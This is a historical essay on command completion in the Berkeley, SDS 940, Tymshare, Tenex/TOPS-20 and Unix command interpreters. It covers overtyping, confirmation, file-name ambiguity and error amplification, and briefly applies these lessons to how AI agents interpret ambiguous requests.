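# Acting on input that looks unambiguous: command completion at Berkeley and in Tenex, and what it shows about AI agents

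## What does it mean for a computer to act on input that looks unambiguous?

In command completion, the user types the first letters of a command or file name and the computer supplies the rest. Designers in the 1960s also called this recognition. An early version ran on the Berkeley Timesharing System, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley wrote between 1964 and 1967. It finished a word as soon as the typed letters fitted only one known name. The firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) designed the Tenex operating system in 1969, after running Berkeley's software for a couple of years. Tenex finished a word only when the user pressed the escape key.

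Both groups had to decide what a computer should do when it finds only one way to read what a person typed. People who build AI agents, programs that take a request in ordinary language and carry it out by operating other software, face a similar choice.

### Time-sharing, the teletype and the executive

Most computers of the early 1960s ran jobs in batches. People handed over a job and came back later for the results, which the Computer History Museum, in *Dartmouth Time-sharing system teleprinter*, compares to using a washing machine. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, each from a separate terminal. Etherton (1967), in *Reference Manual for the Time-Sharing Executive*, calls this use "apparently simultaneous" because the computer divided its time among the users but was fast enough to seem to serve them all at once. Berkeley's designers had in mind people who needed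 to steer a program while it ran. Etherton's example is a programmer testing new code, who has to make a correction after each failure and try again. Someone working that way gives the computer many short commands.

The terminal was usually a teletype, a keyboard joined to a mechanical printer that typed on a roll of paper. Columbia University, in its history of computing on campus, calls the Model 33 by far the most common Teletype of the mid-to-late 1960s. It printed only capital letters and, according to the reference entry *Teletype*, ran at 10 characters per second, so a line of 70 characters took seven seconds. The teletype could not erase what it had printed. When a user of Berkeley's text editor deleted a character, the teletype printed an upward arrow after it, and the user had to remember what the arrow meant.

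Durham and Etherton (1968) explain in *Reference Manual for the Time-Sharing Executive* that a teletype connected to the computer had no direct link between its keyboard and its printer. Software received each keystroke and determined what to print. It usually printed the same character, but it could also print letters the user hadn't typed, and these looked identical on the page. In its own manual for the system, the manufacturer had to underline the computer's part of each example so that readers could distinguish it from the user's typing.

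The user could also keep typing while the computer was printing. Ossanna and Saltzer (1970), in *Technical and Human Engineering Problems in Connecting Terminals to a Time-Sharing System*, thought a good system should allow this, because people often know their next several commands and should be able to type them as fast as they think of them. The printed output could therefore be several commands behind the user.

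The program that received the user's commands was the executive, or "exec", now usually called a command interpreter. Butler Lampson, one of the Berkeley system's designers, described the system to another group of programmers in a series of talks (Lampson, 1966). It had three parts. The monitor handled the hardware and shared out the machine. The exec implemented the command language and kept track of file names. The subsystems were separate programs, such as the text editor and the programming languages, which a user started by typing their names to the exec.

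Commands to the exec were in stylized English, and some were long. The command for getting more storage space, for example, was CHANGE DRUM ASG TO. Long commands are easy to read but tedious to type, and many systems of the time used single letters instead. In *Interactive machine-language programming*, Lampson described a tool for finding errors in programs and gave its most basic operations one character each, reasoning that a user would give each command so many times. Completion let commands be both easy to read and quick to type. The user typed a letter or two, and the teletype printed the whole word at about 100 words a minute, faster than most people type.

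### Four steps from keystroke to effect

Berkeley's text editor, QED, is a short example of what happens between a keystroke and its result. *An Online Editor* (Deutsch and Lampson, 1967) describes its commands in detail. Suppose a user wants to remove lines 12 to 14 of a text.

1. The user types 12,14D.
2. The editor interprets this: D stands for DELETE, and the numbers mark the first and last lines to go.
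3. The editor shows its interpretation by printing the missing letters, so that the paper reads 12,14DELETE.
4. The user types a period, and the editor executes the command. The three lines are gone.

Completion covers the second and third steps. The period is a confirmation, a separate act by which the user lets an already interpreted command run. It comes between showing the command and executing it. With explicit invocation, the system interprets or completes input only when the user asks it to, as with the escape key in Tenex. That request comes earlier, between typing and interpreting. A system can have either one without the other, and it is easy to credit one with protection that only the other could give.

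Any of the four steps can be automated. QED automated typing with its 36 storage buffers. A user who had stored a string of characters in one of them could call it up with two keystrokes, and the editor then behaved as though someone were typing those characters at the keyboard. QED's interpretation of input also went beyond completing words. If the user gave a command such as DELETE without a line number, the editor applied it to the "current line", which depended on what the user had done last. After a search, the current line was the line found; after printing, it was the last line printed; and after a deletion, it was the line just before the deleted ones.

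The current line shows how a safeguard at one step can leave another unprotected. A user who has lost track of it might type D, see DELETE appear, and type the period to confirm. This confirms that the user wants to delete something, but the printed word does not show which line will be deleted, so the user has no chance to object if it is the wrong one. Deutsch and Lampson gave exact rules for the current line because a user who was unsure of it would have to print the lines first, which took a long time.

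A confirmation can also fail as a check if the user gives it too early. In QED the user could type the period while the editor was still printing the rest of the word. Deutsch and Lampson present this as a convenience, and it surely was, since users didn't have to keep pace with the machine. But a practised user could type D and a period in one motion, approving the editor's interpretation before the editor had printed it.

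QED's command for replacing text had two options that differed in when the user saw each replacement. With one, the editor displayed each replacement before making it and waited for the user to accept or reject it. With the other, it displayed each replacement afterwards. Both options showed the user the same information, but only the first let the user prevent a mistake. With the second, the user had to repair it. QED helped somewhat by keeping the most recently deleted block of text in a buffer, unless the block was too big, so that the user could put it back.

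Scientific Data Systems, the company that made Berkeley's computer, sold a commercial version of the Berkeley system with its model 940. The company's *940 Terminal Users Guide* (1968) explains that when a user named a file to write to, the executive looked up the name, printed either OLD FILE or NEW FILE, and waited. The user then pressed carriage return to go ahead or escape to cancel. A user who expected NEW FILE and saw OLD FILE learned in time that the command was about to replace something. This display was more useful than a completed word because it showed a consequence of the command that the command's own words did not reveal.

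### Unambiguous to whom?

The executive on the 940 treated a file name as complete once it had enough characters to distinguish the name from all others "currently defined by the user". Durham and Etherton give a similar rule for commands: the typed letters had to distinguish the intended command from "all other permissible commands". Both rules treat input as unambiguous when it fits exactly one of the options the system considers. Neither checks whether the user meant that option.

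Suppose a user's directory holds a single file, REPORT1, so the letter R is unambiguous. The user also wrote REPORT2 yesterday, but ended the session by typing EXIT instead of LOGOUT. On the 940, LOGOUT added new files to the user's directory, while EXIT discarded any that the user had not already recorded there with a separate command, so REPORT2 is missing from the directory. Today the user types R, meaning REPORT2, and the executive finds one match and takes it. The match is correct given the list, but the list lacks the file the user has in mind, and matching letters more carefully would not reveal that. The fewer files the list contains, the more easily input passes as unambiguous, and taken literally, the rule needs no letters at all when a directory holds one file.

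The same letters can also identify a file one day and be ambiguous the next. If the user had saved REPORT2 properly, R would have matched both files, and only the seventh character would have distinguished them. Dan Murphy, one of the designers of Tenex, points out in *Origins and Development of TOPS-20* (1989) that B or V is enough in a directory containing BIG_PROGRAM_FILE_SOURCE and VERY_LONG_MANUAL_TEXT. Another file beginning with B would make B ambiguous, even if the user's habits and intentions stayed the same.

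The 940 tried to complete file names except when a user was creating a file, when the user had to type the name in full. This makes sense, because a new name can be anything, so the executive has no list to check the letters against.

A system can also remove ambiguity by rule. If the text a QED user searched for occurred on ten lines, the editor started from the line after the last one used and took the first match. Users who knew this rule could work with it, but the single answer came from the rule, and a user who wanted the seventh match still got the first.

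### When a small slip becomes a large one

Error amplification means that a small slip or misreading produces a larger error than it would have if the system had waited. A user who types 21 instead of 12, confirms with a period, and deletes the wrong line has made a harmful slip. But the editor did not amplify it, because it waited for the period and then carried out the command as typed.

Typing ahead is a better example. Suppose someone types two commands in quick succession, one to copy a file and one to delete the original, but misspells a name, so the copy fails. If the computer runs the second command anyway, the user loses the file, whereas stopping after the failure would have meant only a few seconds of retyping. Ossanna and Saltzer had this kind of problem in mind when they wrote that programs must be able to discard typed-ahead input after an error, "to prevent compounding of errors".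 Murphy similarly notes that a wrong command wastes at least the time spent typing it, and that the loss may be much greater if it sets off a wrong action.

A bad outcome under automatic completion is therefore evidence of amplification only if the same slip would have done less harm on a system that did not complete commands automatically.

### From command interpreters to AI agents

A command interpreter has a table of commands and a directory of files, so it can count how many entries match what the user typed. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions with software tools, often many in a row. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A user might write "clear out the old reports" to an agent. "Old" could mean last year's, superseded, or finished, and "clear out" could mean delete or move to an archive. No table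 lists the permissible readings of that sentence, so the agent cannot establish that exactly one fits. It can instead choose the reading that seems most likely and proceed, much as QED settled on the first match. That reading is an inferred intent, a conclusion about what the user wants that goes beyond what the user said.

The other difference is how much one request sets in motion. A short QED command could change every minus sign in a text to a plus, but it was still one operation, and the user could read its scope on the paper before typing the period. An agent asked to clear out the old reports may list a directory, open several files to see what they are, delete some, correct an index that mentions them, and write to a colleague about the change. The four steps recur at each action, and the agent itself now supplies most of the input. If it misread "old" at the start, every later action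 depends on that mistake, much as the typed-ahead deletion depended on a copy that had never happened.

Whether we can learn anything about such agents from the history of command completion depends on two questions. The first is whether errors do more harm when the system acts at once than when it waits. The second is whether waiting for an explicit request prevents that extra harm. The second question is harder to answer for agents than it looks, because a person who types a request has already explicitly asked the agent to interpret something, but only once, before any of the actions that follow.

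## What went wrong with automatic completion at Berkeley?

Berkeley's executive checked its list of commands after every letter the user typed. As soon as only one command matched, it printed the rest of that command, which Etherton calls "taking wings" in the February 1967 manual. If no command matched, it printed a question mark and started a new line.

The executive printed the rest of a command without running it. For most commands, the user then had to type a period to confirm, as in QED. Any other character usually cancelled the command, and no other character could run it. Etherton advised users to press the rubout key to be sure of cancelling, because the executive's response to other characters was "not well-defined".

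The number of letters users had to type for a command depended on the other commands on the list. In February 1967, a single K was enough for KILL PROGRAM, which released the memory holding the user's program. COPY needed three letters, because CONTINUE and two other commands also began with CO. The November 1968 manual, by Durham and Etherton, includes a new file-storage program called KDF. Users started it by typing its name, so K alone no longer identified KILL PROGRAM.

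In the executive's normal mode, automatic completion caused errors when a user typed more than the minimum needed to identify a command. For example, RES matched only RESET, which released all of the user's memory, so after the S the executive printed ET and waited for a period. A user who typed the whole word sent an E instead, which cancelled the command. Etherton explains that the designers wanted to save labor, but that completion could do the opposite for "a beginner who habitually oversteps the required minimum input". Such a user ended up "invariably corrupting his command and getting an error response".

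### Beginner, novice and expert

The executive had three modes, which users selected with the commands BEGINNER, NOVICE and EXPERT. EXPERT, the normal mode, worked as described above. If the user typed letters while the executive was busy, it stored them in an input buffer and read them in order when it was ready.

BEGINNER mode removed the problem by turning off completion, so the user had to type every command in full. But in EXPERT mode, BE was enough to identify the BEGINNER command, so a beginner who typed the whole word to switch modes would, by the manual's rules, cancel the command with the G.

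NOVICE mode was a compromise. The user typed enough letters to identify the command. If three or fewer characters remained, the user had to type those too. If four or more remained, the executive printed them and ignored anything the user typed in the meantime. According to *Reference Manual Time-Sharing System* (Deutsch, Durham and Lampson, 1968), the program did this by waiting until the teletype had finished printing and then emptying the input buffer. The manual also lists the two bits that recorded each user's mode, one of which is labeled IDIOT.

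NOVICE mode would have dealt with many surplus letters. After COP, for example, the executive had to print Y FROM FILE, 11 characters that took a teletype just over a second. A user who typed the Y of COPY during that second lost it without harm. But the protection lasted only as long as the printing. After BE, the executive printed GINNER in about six tenths of a second. Someone typing five letters a second would type only three of those letters in that time, and the fourth would arrive after the executive had started accepting input again. The mode also discarded letters typed ahead on purpose, so a quick user who typed COP and went straight on to a file name would lose most of the name.

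By November 1968, users had another way to avoid automatic completion. If they put a command in single quotation marks, the executive waited for the closing mark. They could type that mark at any point after typing enough letters to identify the command, so 'RECOVER' worked as well as 'RECOVER FROM FILE'. This was close to completion on request, but it took two extra keystrokes, and users had to remember to type the first mark before starting the command.

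### The extra Y

Murphy, who knew the Berkeley system from his time at BBN, gives the best-known example of what went wrong. A user who wants to copy a file starts typing COPY. After COP, the system recognizes the command and supplies the Y, but the user is already typing the last letter and enters a second Y. The system takes this second Y as the start of the next field, which is for the first file name. The intended COPY OLDFIL NEWFIL becomes COPY Y OLDFIL NEWFIL, which puts the name of the old file where the name of the new one should be.

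Murphy calls this "overtyping". The user types correct letters after the system has already completed the word, so they land in the next field.

In EXPERT mode, the executive took letters in order, so a Y typed after COP went to the next field no matter how long the user waited to type it. Typing speed mattered because the only signal to stop was the completion itself. A slow typist would see the teletype print the end of the word and stop. Someone typing five letters a second would type the Y a fifth of a second after the P, with hardly any time to notice the printing and stop. Murphy recalls that the system suited slow typists, who benefited from typing as little as possible, but was "a source of maddening frustration" to fast ones.

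When the machine was busy, everyone had the fast typist's problem, and Murphy says automatic completion was then "a disaster for everybody". Deutsch and colleagues describe how the system set a program aside while the program waited for input from the teletype. To respond to a letter, the system had to start the program again, which could mean waiting for another user's turn to end and fetching the program's memory from a magnetic drum. The more people were using the machine, the longer a completion took, and the more letters even a moderate typist would have typed by then.

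The teletype printout did not help much either. If the user typed a letter while the teletype was printing something else, the system did not print that letter until the program read it, so that input and output would not get mixed up. But an extra Y therefore appeared only after the completed command, in the wrong place, and by then the user might have typed the rest of the line.

Experienced users could learn the abbreviations for commands, and Murphy says they rarely fell into the trap with those. File names were harder, because the system completed them the same way but the list of names kept changing. Suppose a directory contains OLDFIL and OLDER. The user must type four letters, OLDF, to identify the first. If the user then deletes OLDER and no other name begins with O, one letter is enough, and typing OLDF out of habit enters three letters too many.

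The Berkeley manual does not quite support Murphy's account of what happened next. According to Deutsch and colleagues, after completing a file name the system normally waited for a confirming character, such as a space, comma, period or carriage return. If the user typed a letter instead, the system printed a question mark and ignored the letter. Under that rule, a user who typed too much of a file name got a row of question marks, and only surplus letters from a command moved into the next field. But the manual dates from October 1968, and BBN may have run a version with a different rule. Murphy may also have applied the COPY example too broadly to file names when looking back.

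### Could an extra letter destroy a file?

Murphy writes that the shifted names would at least produce an error, and that "in pathological cases" they could do major damage. He doesn't work through such a case, so the one below is reconstructed from the rules in the Berkeley manuals and is not a recorded incident. It assumes that COPY used the normal rule for confirming file names, which a program could switch off.

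The executive is in EXPERT mode, and a directory contains three files: OLDFIL, NEWFIL and YEARLY. The user wants to replace the contents of NEWFIL with a copy of OLDFIL, and types COPY OLDFIL NEWFIL followed by a period, without looking up.

1. After COP, the executive prints Y FROM FILE and is ready for the name of the file to copy.
2. The user's Y arrives. Only YEARLY begins with Y, so the executive prints EARLY.
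3. The space that the user typed after COPY arrives and confirms YEARLY. The executive prints TO and is ready for the name of the file that will receive the copy.
4. The O of OLDFIL arrives. Only one file fits, so the executive prints LDFIL. The user's own L, D, F, I and L produce five question marks.
5. The command now reads COPY FROM FILE YEARLY TO OLDFIL, and a period will run it.

If the user types a period at this point, the contents of YEARLY will replace those of OLDFIL, the file the user wanted to copy. Both editions of the executive manual state that when the receiving file already exists, its previous contents are lost.

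But the user in the example next types a space and the N of NEWFIL, and neither can run the command. The slip has left one file name too many, and the user types the extra name where the executive needs a period. The damage could still happen, but it would take a second mistake. The user would have to stop after OLDFIL, perhaps to let a slow machine catch up, glance at a line that seems to have everything a copy command needs, and confirm it out of habit.

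The period is much less useful if the user leaves out the space between COPY and the file name, which they had no need to type because the executive printed its own spacing after a command. The Y still selects YEARLY, but nothing confirms it yet. The letters OLDFIL produce only six question marks, and the space after them confirms YEARLY as the file to copy. The N fits both NEWFIL and NOTHING, a built-in name for output that the user wants to discard, so the executive waits for the E before it selects NEWFIL. The remaining four letters produce four more question marks, and then the period comes where the executive expects it and runs the command. NEWFIL now contains a copy of YEARLY. The user expected to overwrite NEWFIL anyway, so they have not yet lost anything they wanted to keep, but if they now delete OLDFIL because they think they have copied it, they lose its contents. The question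 marks should be a warning, but a fast typist on a busy machine could have typed the period before the first one appeared.

The Berkeley system also had the OLD FILE or NEW FILE notice for output files, but the notice did not appear in either version of this accident. Deutsch and colleagues explain that the system printed it only for names in quotation marks, which users had to type in full and which were the only names that could create a new file. A name that the executive had completed always belonged to an existing file, so the system printed no notice for it.

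The manufacturer's version had stronger safeguards. Scientific Data Systems' *SDS 940 Time-Sharing System Technical Manual* (1967) describes a system that printed one of the two messages after any output name and accepted only a carriage return or a line feed as confirmation. According to the manual, this was meant to make it harder for users to destroy old files, or create new ones, by accident. In either version of the accident, the executive would have printed OLD FILE as soon as it completed the output name, and treated the user's next letter as a refusal.

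### Was the problem typing errors?

The Berkeley system turned correct input into an error, rather than magnifying a typing mistake. The Y in COPY is the fourth letter of a correctly spelled command, and a system that waited for the end of the word would have accepted it. The Berkeley executive treated the word as finished while the user was still typing it.

Automatic completion often handled real typing errors better. If a user typed CPOY, the executive printed a question mark after the second letter, because no command began with CP. A system that read whole lines would not have reported the mistake until the end of the line.

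The letters after the mistake could still cause trouble for someone typing ahead. The manual's rule was that the executive stored early letters and took them in order, with no exception for letters that followed an error. Suppose the user had typed CPOY OLDFIL before the first question mark appeared. Going by the 1967 list, the executive would refuse CP and keep trying to read the remaining letters as a command until it reached FI, which fit only FILE DIRECTORY. The final L would then select LONG, which printed details of every file the user owned. Two transposed letters would have started a long listing at ten characters a second. Compared with a system that waits, this is error amplification, although it requires both completion and letters typed ahead.

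A mistyped letter could also produce a different command. A user who wanted RECOVER, which restored a saved session, needed to type only REC. Typing RES by mistake gave RESET. This would usually have done little harm, because RECOVER also replaced what was in the user's memory. RESET did not touch the file holding the saved session, so the user could try again.

A mistake with RELEASE could have done more harm. In the February 1967 manual, RELEASE freed the memory of the subsystem the user had last been using, such as the text editor, and left the user's own program alone. RESET freed both. The executive could recognize the commands from REL and RES, and the user then needed to type only a period to run them. A user who meant RELEASE but typed RES and a period without pausing would have lost a program they wanted to keep. In BEGINNER mode, the same slip would have produced RESEASE, which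 the executive would have refused. Completion therefore made this error more harmful, although the error was unlikely because S and L are almost at opposite ends of their row on the keyboard.

L and K, on the other hand, are neighbors on the keyboard. In February 1967, hitting K when starting to type LINK TO would have produced KILL PROGRAM, but the user's next letter, I, would have cancelled it. The period worked well against mistakes like this one, in which the user kept typing letters. It helped much less when the wrong letter was the last one before the period, or when an extra letter left the rest of the command looking normal.

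Users could also type their confirmations long in advance. The 1967 executive had a command, COMMANDS FROM, that took its input from a file instead of the keyboard, so the confirming periods were already in the file. If the user had abbreviated a file name there and the directory had since changed, the same letters could select a different file, and the stored period would confirm it with nobody watching.

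### How strong is the evidence?

There is good evidence that overtyping happened. Etherton's warning was written while people were using the system, and it comes from the group that wrote the system, who had little reason to invent a fault in it. The words "habitually" and "invariably" suggest that the group had seen the problem often. Murphy, writing independently at another site, describes the same problem with a different example.

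Etherton and Murphy disagree about who had trouble with automatic completion. Etherton treated it as a difficulty for beginners, to be remedied with a simpler mode. Murphy said it also affected experienced users, especially those who typed fast or worked on a crowded machine. Both can be right about their own users, but Murphy's account is the only evidence for the wider claim. He published it in 1989, some twenty years after BBN had used the Berkeley system, to explain why he and his colleagues had designed something else. His explanation of why speed and load made things worse is plausible because it fits the manuals' descriptions of the buffer and the delayed printing, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurred. Neither his account nor the manuals include error counts or describe a particular file that anyone lost.

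Not everyone who ran the system concluded that automatic completion was a mistake. Berkeley still had EXPERT as the normal mode in November 1968, 21 months after the first of these warnings. Scientific Data Systems kept automatic completion of file names in the version it sold, as its 1968 guide for terminal users shows. For someone who knew the minimums, completion turned two or three keystrokes into a readable command, and surplus letters usually led to nothing worse than a question mark and a second try. BBN weighed the same advantages and drawbacks and decided that Tenex users would have to ask for completion.

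## Did the Tenex escape key solve the problem?

The escape key solved the problem of overtyping. In Tenex, letters stayed in the same field until the user ended it, so someone who typed all of COPY no longer got a stray Y in the file name. But users could still pick the wrong file, and BBN relied on other parts of the system to limit the damage when they did.

BBN planned the fix while Tenex was still a set of design memos. Tenex went into service in June 1970, according to Murphy, but BBN's *The TEN-SYS Executive* (1969), which uses the project's early name, already describes a scheme that would "permit over-typing". The user would type as much of a name as they thought was unique, then a character to end it. Alt-mode, another label for the escape key, would make the system print the rest of the name, while a space or a carriage return would end the name without printing the rest.

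### How completion on request worked

*TENEX, A Paged Time Sharing System for the PDP-10* (Bobrow, Burchfiel and colleagues, 1972) gives the example of a user who wants to rename the file ALPHA.MAC to BETA.

1. The user types REN and presses escape. The executive prints AME to finish the command, then (EXISTING FILE).
2. The user types ALPHA and presses escape. The executive prints .MAC to finish the file name, then (TO BE).
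3. The user types BETA.

The words in parentheses are guide words, which showed the user what to type next. The designers called them "noise words" because the executive didn't need them, and users who knew the command could leave them out.

Pressing escape printed nothing, so the finished line was easy to read but looked as if the user had typed all of it. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) developed TOPS-20 from Tenex and first shipped it in 1976. *Recognition*, a help text for TOPS-20, warns that people looking back at a printout may not remember where they pressed escape. It suggests typing in lowercase to distinguish the user's text from the system's additions, which were in capitals.

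Pressing escape did not guarantee a completion. If the letters matched more than one name, the executive rang the terminal's bell and waited for more letters. If they matched none, it printed a question mark and the user had to type that part again.

A user who was stuck could type a question mark to see the options. DEC's *TOPS-20 User's Guide* (1988) gives an example with the INFORMATION command. The user types T and presses escape, and the bell rings because both TAPE-PARAMETERS and TERMINAL-MODE begin with T. When the user types a question mark, the system lists those two options and prints the unfinished command again. The user then adds an E, presses escape, and gets TERMINAL-MODE. Murphy compares the question mark feature to a menu that appears only when the user asks for it, which made it practical on terminals too slow to show full menus.

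Version 7 of TOPS-20 also completed part of a name when it could not complete all of it. If a directory contained EMACS, EXTRA and EXTUSR, and a user typed EX and pressed escape, the system would add the T that the last two names share. The user would then have to choose between them.

### Why typing speed stopped mattering

Completion on request could still be slow on a busy machine, but a delay no longer changed what the user's letters meant. Suppose a user types COP, escape, OLDFIL, escape and NEWFIL without looking up. Each escape marks the end of a field, so the executive can separate the fields correctly whether it responds at once or ten seconds later. At Berkeley, the executive determined where the command ended, and the user had to notice before typing the next letter.

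The new design also used less computing power, which some people at the time thought command completion wasted. The Berkeley executive had to examine every letter as it arrived, whereas Tenex waited for a request. Murphy (1969), in *Terminal Usage and Conventions*, proposed that a Tenex program reading a file name should resume only when the user typed a character that ended the name. The system would then spend less time moving programs in and out of memory, and users could delete letters back to the start of the name before any program had acted on them.

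Typing ahead could still go wrong if a name was ambiguous. Suppose the directory contains both OLDFIL and OLDER, and the user types OLD, escape and NEWFIL before the executive has responded. OLD matches both files, so the executive rings the bell and waits for more letters. If it then reads NEWFIL as those letters, it will look for a file called OLDNEWFIL. Text has again ended up in the wrong field, but this time the likely result is an error message instead of a command that looks normal.

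BBN did not publish error counts from before and after the change, and the praise for the escape key comes largely from Murphy, who helped design the system. But the claim that the key cured overtyping follows from the rule that only the user could end a field, so it doesn't depend on his memory.

### When did a command actually run?

Escape completed a command but did not run it. DEC's guide tells users to finish every TOPS-20 command with the return key, which confirmed the command. A user who typed a question mark after a complete command such as DAYTIME got the message "Confirm with carriage return". Pressing escape there only rang the bell. As at Berkeley, users had to confirm a command separately, but in TOPS-20 completion also happened only when they asked for it.

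Users could also skip completion. The executive accepted DIR for DIRECTORY without printing the missing letters, which suited people who knew the commands and wanted to type quickly. For a one-word command, the return key both ended the abbreviation and confirmed the command, so the user did not see how the system had interpreted the letters until it had acted on them.

In TOPS-20, some of these abbreviations were ambiguous. DIS stood for DISABLE, although DISCARD and DISMOUNT begin with the same letters. DEC explains that a few such abbreviations stood for frequently used commands. LOG meant LOGIN if the user was logged out and LOGOUT if they were logged in. This was usually what people wanted, but someone who had lost track of whether they were logged in could type LOG to log in and be logged out instead.

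BBN was stricter about file names. The 1969 memo would have let users abbreviate them silently, with a space or a carriage return. By 1972 BBN had dropped this, and users who wanted to shorten a file name had to press escape, which made the system print the rest. Bobrow and colleagues explain that the printed record then showed exactly what had been done. The record mattered more for files than for commands because a directory could change several times in one session.

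### Why not just ignore the extra letters?

Another way to deal with overtyping was to keep automatic recognition but accept the rest of the word if the user typed it. Tymshare, which sold time on the same model of computer, did this in 1967. Its *Reference Manual for the Time-Sharing Executive* (Van Vlear, 1967) explains that once the typed letters identified a command or an input file, the executive went on accepting letters that matched the rest of the name, so the Y of COPY caused no error. If the next letter did not match, the executive reported an error and discarded everything waiting in the input buffer. A space, slash or other non-letter ended the name.

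BBN considered a similar rule. Murphy, who does not mention Tymshare, says he and his colleagues spent a lot of time on ways to handle surplus letters, but every method left "a large class of time-dependent errors". He gives no example, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose a directory contains two files, EARLY and YEARLY, and the executive completes COPY after the P and prints the space that follows, as Berkeley's did. One user types the whole word COPY and then EARLY. Another types COP, stops when the completion appears, and then types YEARLY. Both have typed the same letters, COPYEARLY. The executive will copy the wrong file for the second user if it treats the Y as the end of COPY, and for the first user if it treats the Y as the start of a file name.

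The executive could try to tell the two apart by timing, assuming that someone who pauses after the P has seen the completion. But the user might just be a slow typist, and on a busy machine a fast typist might send the Y well before the completion appears. The same keystrokes would then copy different files depending on how quickly the user typed and how many other people were using the computer.

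Tymshare's version avoided most of this trouble because users had to put something other than a letter between the command and the file name. The E in COPYEARLY did not match anything in COPY, so the executive would have reported an error instead of choosing a file. Murphy's objection is strong against Berkeley's system, which let one field run straight into the next, but much weaker against Tymshare's. In both Tymshare's system and Tenex, users could type as much of a word as they liked and then mark where it ended.

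Timing still made some difference at Tymshare. If a user mistyped COPY as COPT and had already entered the rest of the line, the executive discarded all of it. If the executive detected the mistake before the rest of the line arrived, it discarded only what it had received so far and might read the rest as a new command. This would usually have produced a second error message, but it shows how hard it was to keep typing speed from having any effect in a system that let people type ahead.

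### Why not let users switch it off?

BBN also considered a mode for turning automatic completion on or off, but decided that this would not make completion more usable. Someone who turned it on would still have had to watch for the moment the system finished a word.

Murphy had a broader objection to modes like Berkeley's, which sorted users into beginners, novices and experts. Someone who copies files every day may never have used a magnetic tape, and so needs help with the tape commands but not with COPY. Murphy also noticed that some very experienced Tenex users kept asking for guide words because they liked the reassurance that they were on the right track.

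Tenex users could instead choose how much help they wanted with each word. They could type it in full, abbreviate it, or press escape, and could do all three in the same command. In DEC's guide, a user logs in by typing LOG and a space, then a full user name and a password, and presses escape only when they need to know what comes next. The system prints (ACCOUNT), and the user types the account number. Each completion took one extra keystroke, which people who typed commands in full didn't need.

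### The wrong file could still be the only match

Waiting for the escape key did not help when the only matching name was not the one the user meant. In Murphy's example directory, B is enough to identify BIG_PROGRAM_FILE_SOURCE and V is enough to identify VERY_LONG_MANUAL_TEXT, and the two letters are adjacent on the keyboard. Someone who types V instead of B and presses escape gets the full, valid name of the wrong file.

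If the same person had typed the whole name with the same mistake, the system would have looked for VIG_PROGRAM_FILE_SOURCE and found nothing. Completion turned a harmless typo into the selection of a real file. This error amplification happens whether the system completes the name automatically or waits for the escape key.

Tenex did let users reduce the risk easily. Extra letters before the escape did no harm, so a user could type BIG instead of B. Hitting V by mistake would then produce VIG, which matches neither file. Berkeley users had to stop at the minimum to avoid overtyping, so they could not use extra letters to check their typing.

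Users could also catch the mistake by reading the completed name before they pressed return. DEC's guide lists this first among the advantages of completion. But as with the period in QED, a user in a hurry could press return before the name appeared.

### When an abbreviation changed its meaning

DEC warned that abbreviations of one or two letters might stop working as it added commands to TOPS-20. This was a nuisance but usually safe, because letters that matched two commands produced a bell or an error. It was more dangerous when a new name replaced an old one. If a user deletes BIG_PROGRAM_FILE_SOURCE and later creates BUDGET, typing B and pressing escape selects BUDGET. The bell does not ring because only one file matches, so only the printed name shows that B now selects a different file.

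A new file could also take over an abbreviation if its name was that abbreviation. In *Ten-Sys File Structures* (1969), by Murphy, Strollo, Tomlinson and colleagues, the system looks first for an exact match, then for a single name that begins with the typed letters. Suppose someone usually types FO to select a file called FOO. If they could create another file called FO, typing FO would then select the new file.

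BBN planned to prevent this by forbidding any new name that was the beginning of an existing one. But under that rule, a user who tried to create FO in a directory containing FOO would get FOO instead, because the system would treat FO as an abbreviation.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong choice

Tymshare and Scientific Data Systems also tried to make a wrong choice less harmful. Both required users to type some file names in full when a command would write to the file. The rule covered disc files with names between slashes and tape files with names in quotation marks. Users could abbreviate these names when reading from a file, but a single mistaken letter could not select one for overwriting. Names without slashes or quotation marks did not have this protection.

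The OLD FILE or NEW FILE message in the Scientific Data Systems version dealt with a different mistake, typing a full name correctly but forgetting that the file already existed. In the company's 1968 guide, COPY, SAVE and DUMP have this check, but DELETE does not. Once the user typed DELETE and a file name and pressed return, the file was gone from the directory.

The check also depended on the user's attention. The user pressed return to go ahead after either message, and NEW FILE was usually nothing to worry about. Someone who copied files often could get used to pressing return twice, and would then approve replacing an old file as quickly as creating a new one.

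Each time a user wrote to a file, Tenex normally created a new version and kept the earlier one, without prompting the user. Bobrow and colleagues say that this protected users who wrote to the wrong file by accident. A user who copied YEARLY over OLDFIL could go back to the earlier version of OLDFIL, even if they had not noticed the mistake at the time.

TOPS-20 kept this arrangement and could show users what was about to happen. In one of DEC's examples, a user copies a file to TEST.TXT, which already exists as version 3. When the user presses escape after the name, the system adds the number 4 and the words "New generation". The message gave the user much the same information as OLD FILE, but missing it mattered much less.

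Keeping old versions of files gave users limited protection. Some installations kept only a few versions of each file, and the system deleted the oldest when a user exceeded the limit. If a user deleted a file without giving a version number, the system deleted all its versions. TOPS-20 had an UNDELETE command for restoring deleted files.

The version numbers make it harder to judge the escape key from users' experience alone. A Tenex user who lost fewer files than a Berkeley user may have made fewer mistakes because of the key, or may have made just as many and recovered from them. The key ended overtyping, but the version numbers did more to protect someone who selected the wrong file and pressed return.

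### Completion on Unix

Programmers later brought both kinds of completion to Unix. In *command completion*, a Unix user signing as psl (1982) recalled that the shell, or command interpreter, on Harvard's first Unix system completed commands from a list of known names. He found it "a little too helpful". Harvard replaced it with a shell that let users complete a command by pressing escape if they wanted to, so typing "re" and then escape produced "rename".

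Harvard seems to have made the same change as BBN, but the evidence is thin. psl calls the new completion "optional", which suggests that the old one was automatic, but he does not say what was wrong with the old one or that this was why Harvard replaced it. He did like seeing a command before running it. In the new shell, pressing escape on an empty line brought back the previous command, which the user could then edit. A rival shell had a similar feature but showed the command only after the user had committed to it, which he thought required "more blind faith".

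The next day, Mukesh Prasad (1982), in *TOPS-20 like command recognition for unix*, described a less successful experiment at Yale. Programmers there had added TOPS-20's completion and question-mark help to a Unix shell, but regular Unix users rarely used them, and never to complete a command. Prasad used completion only occasionally, for file names.

He blamed the difference on the number of commands and the length of their names. Typing L and a question mark in TOPS-20 listed five commands, along with a note that system programs were also possible. The same request in Yale's shell listed 26, and a list of every command filled more than three screens. Unix names were also so short that there was often nothing left to complete once the user had typed enough to identify one. TOPS-20's long, descriptive names were easy for beginners to understand but tedious to type without completion.

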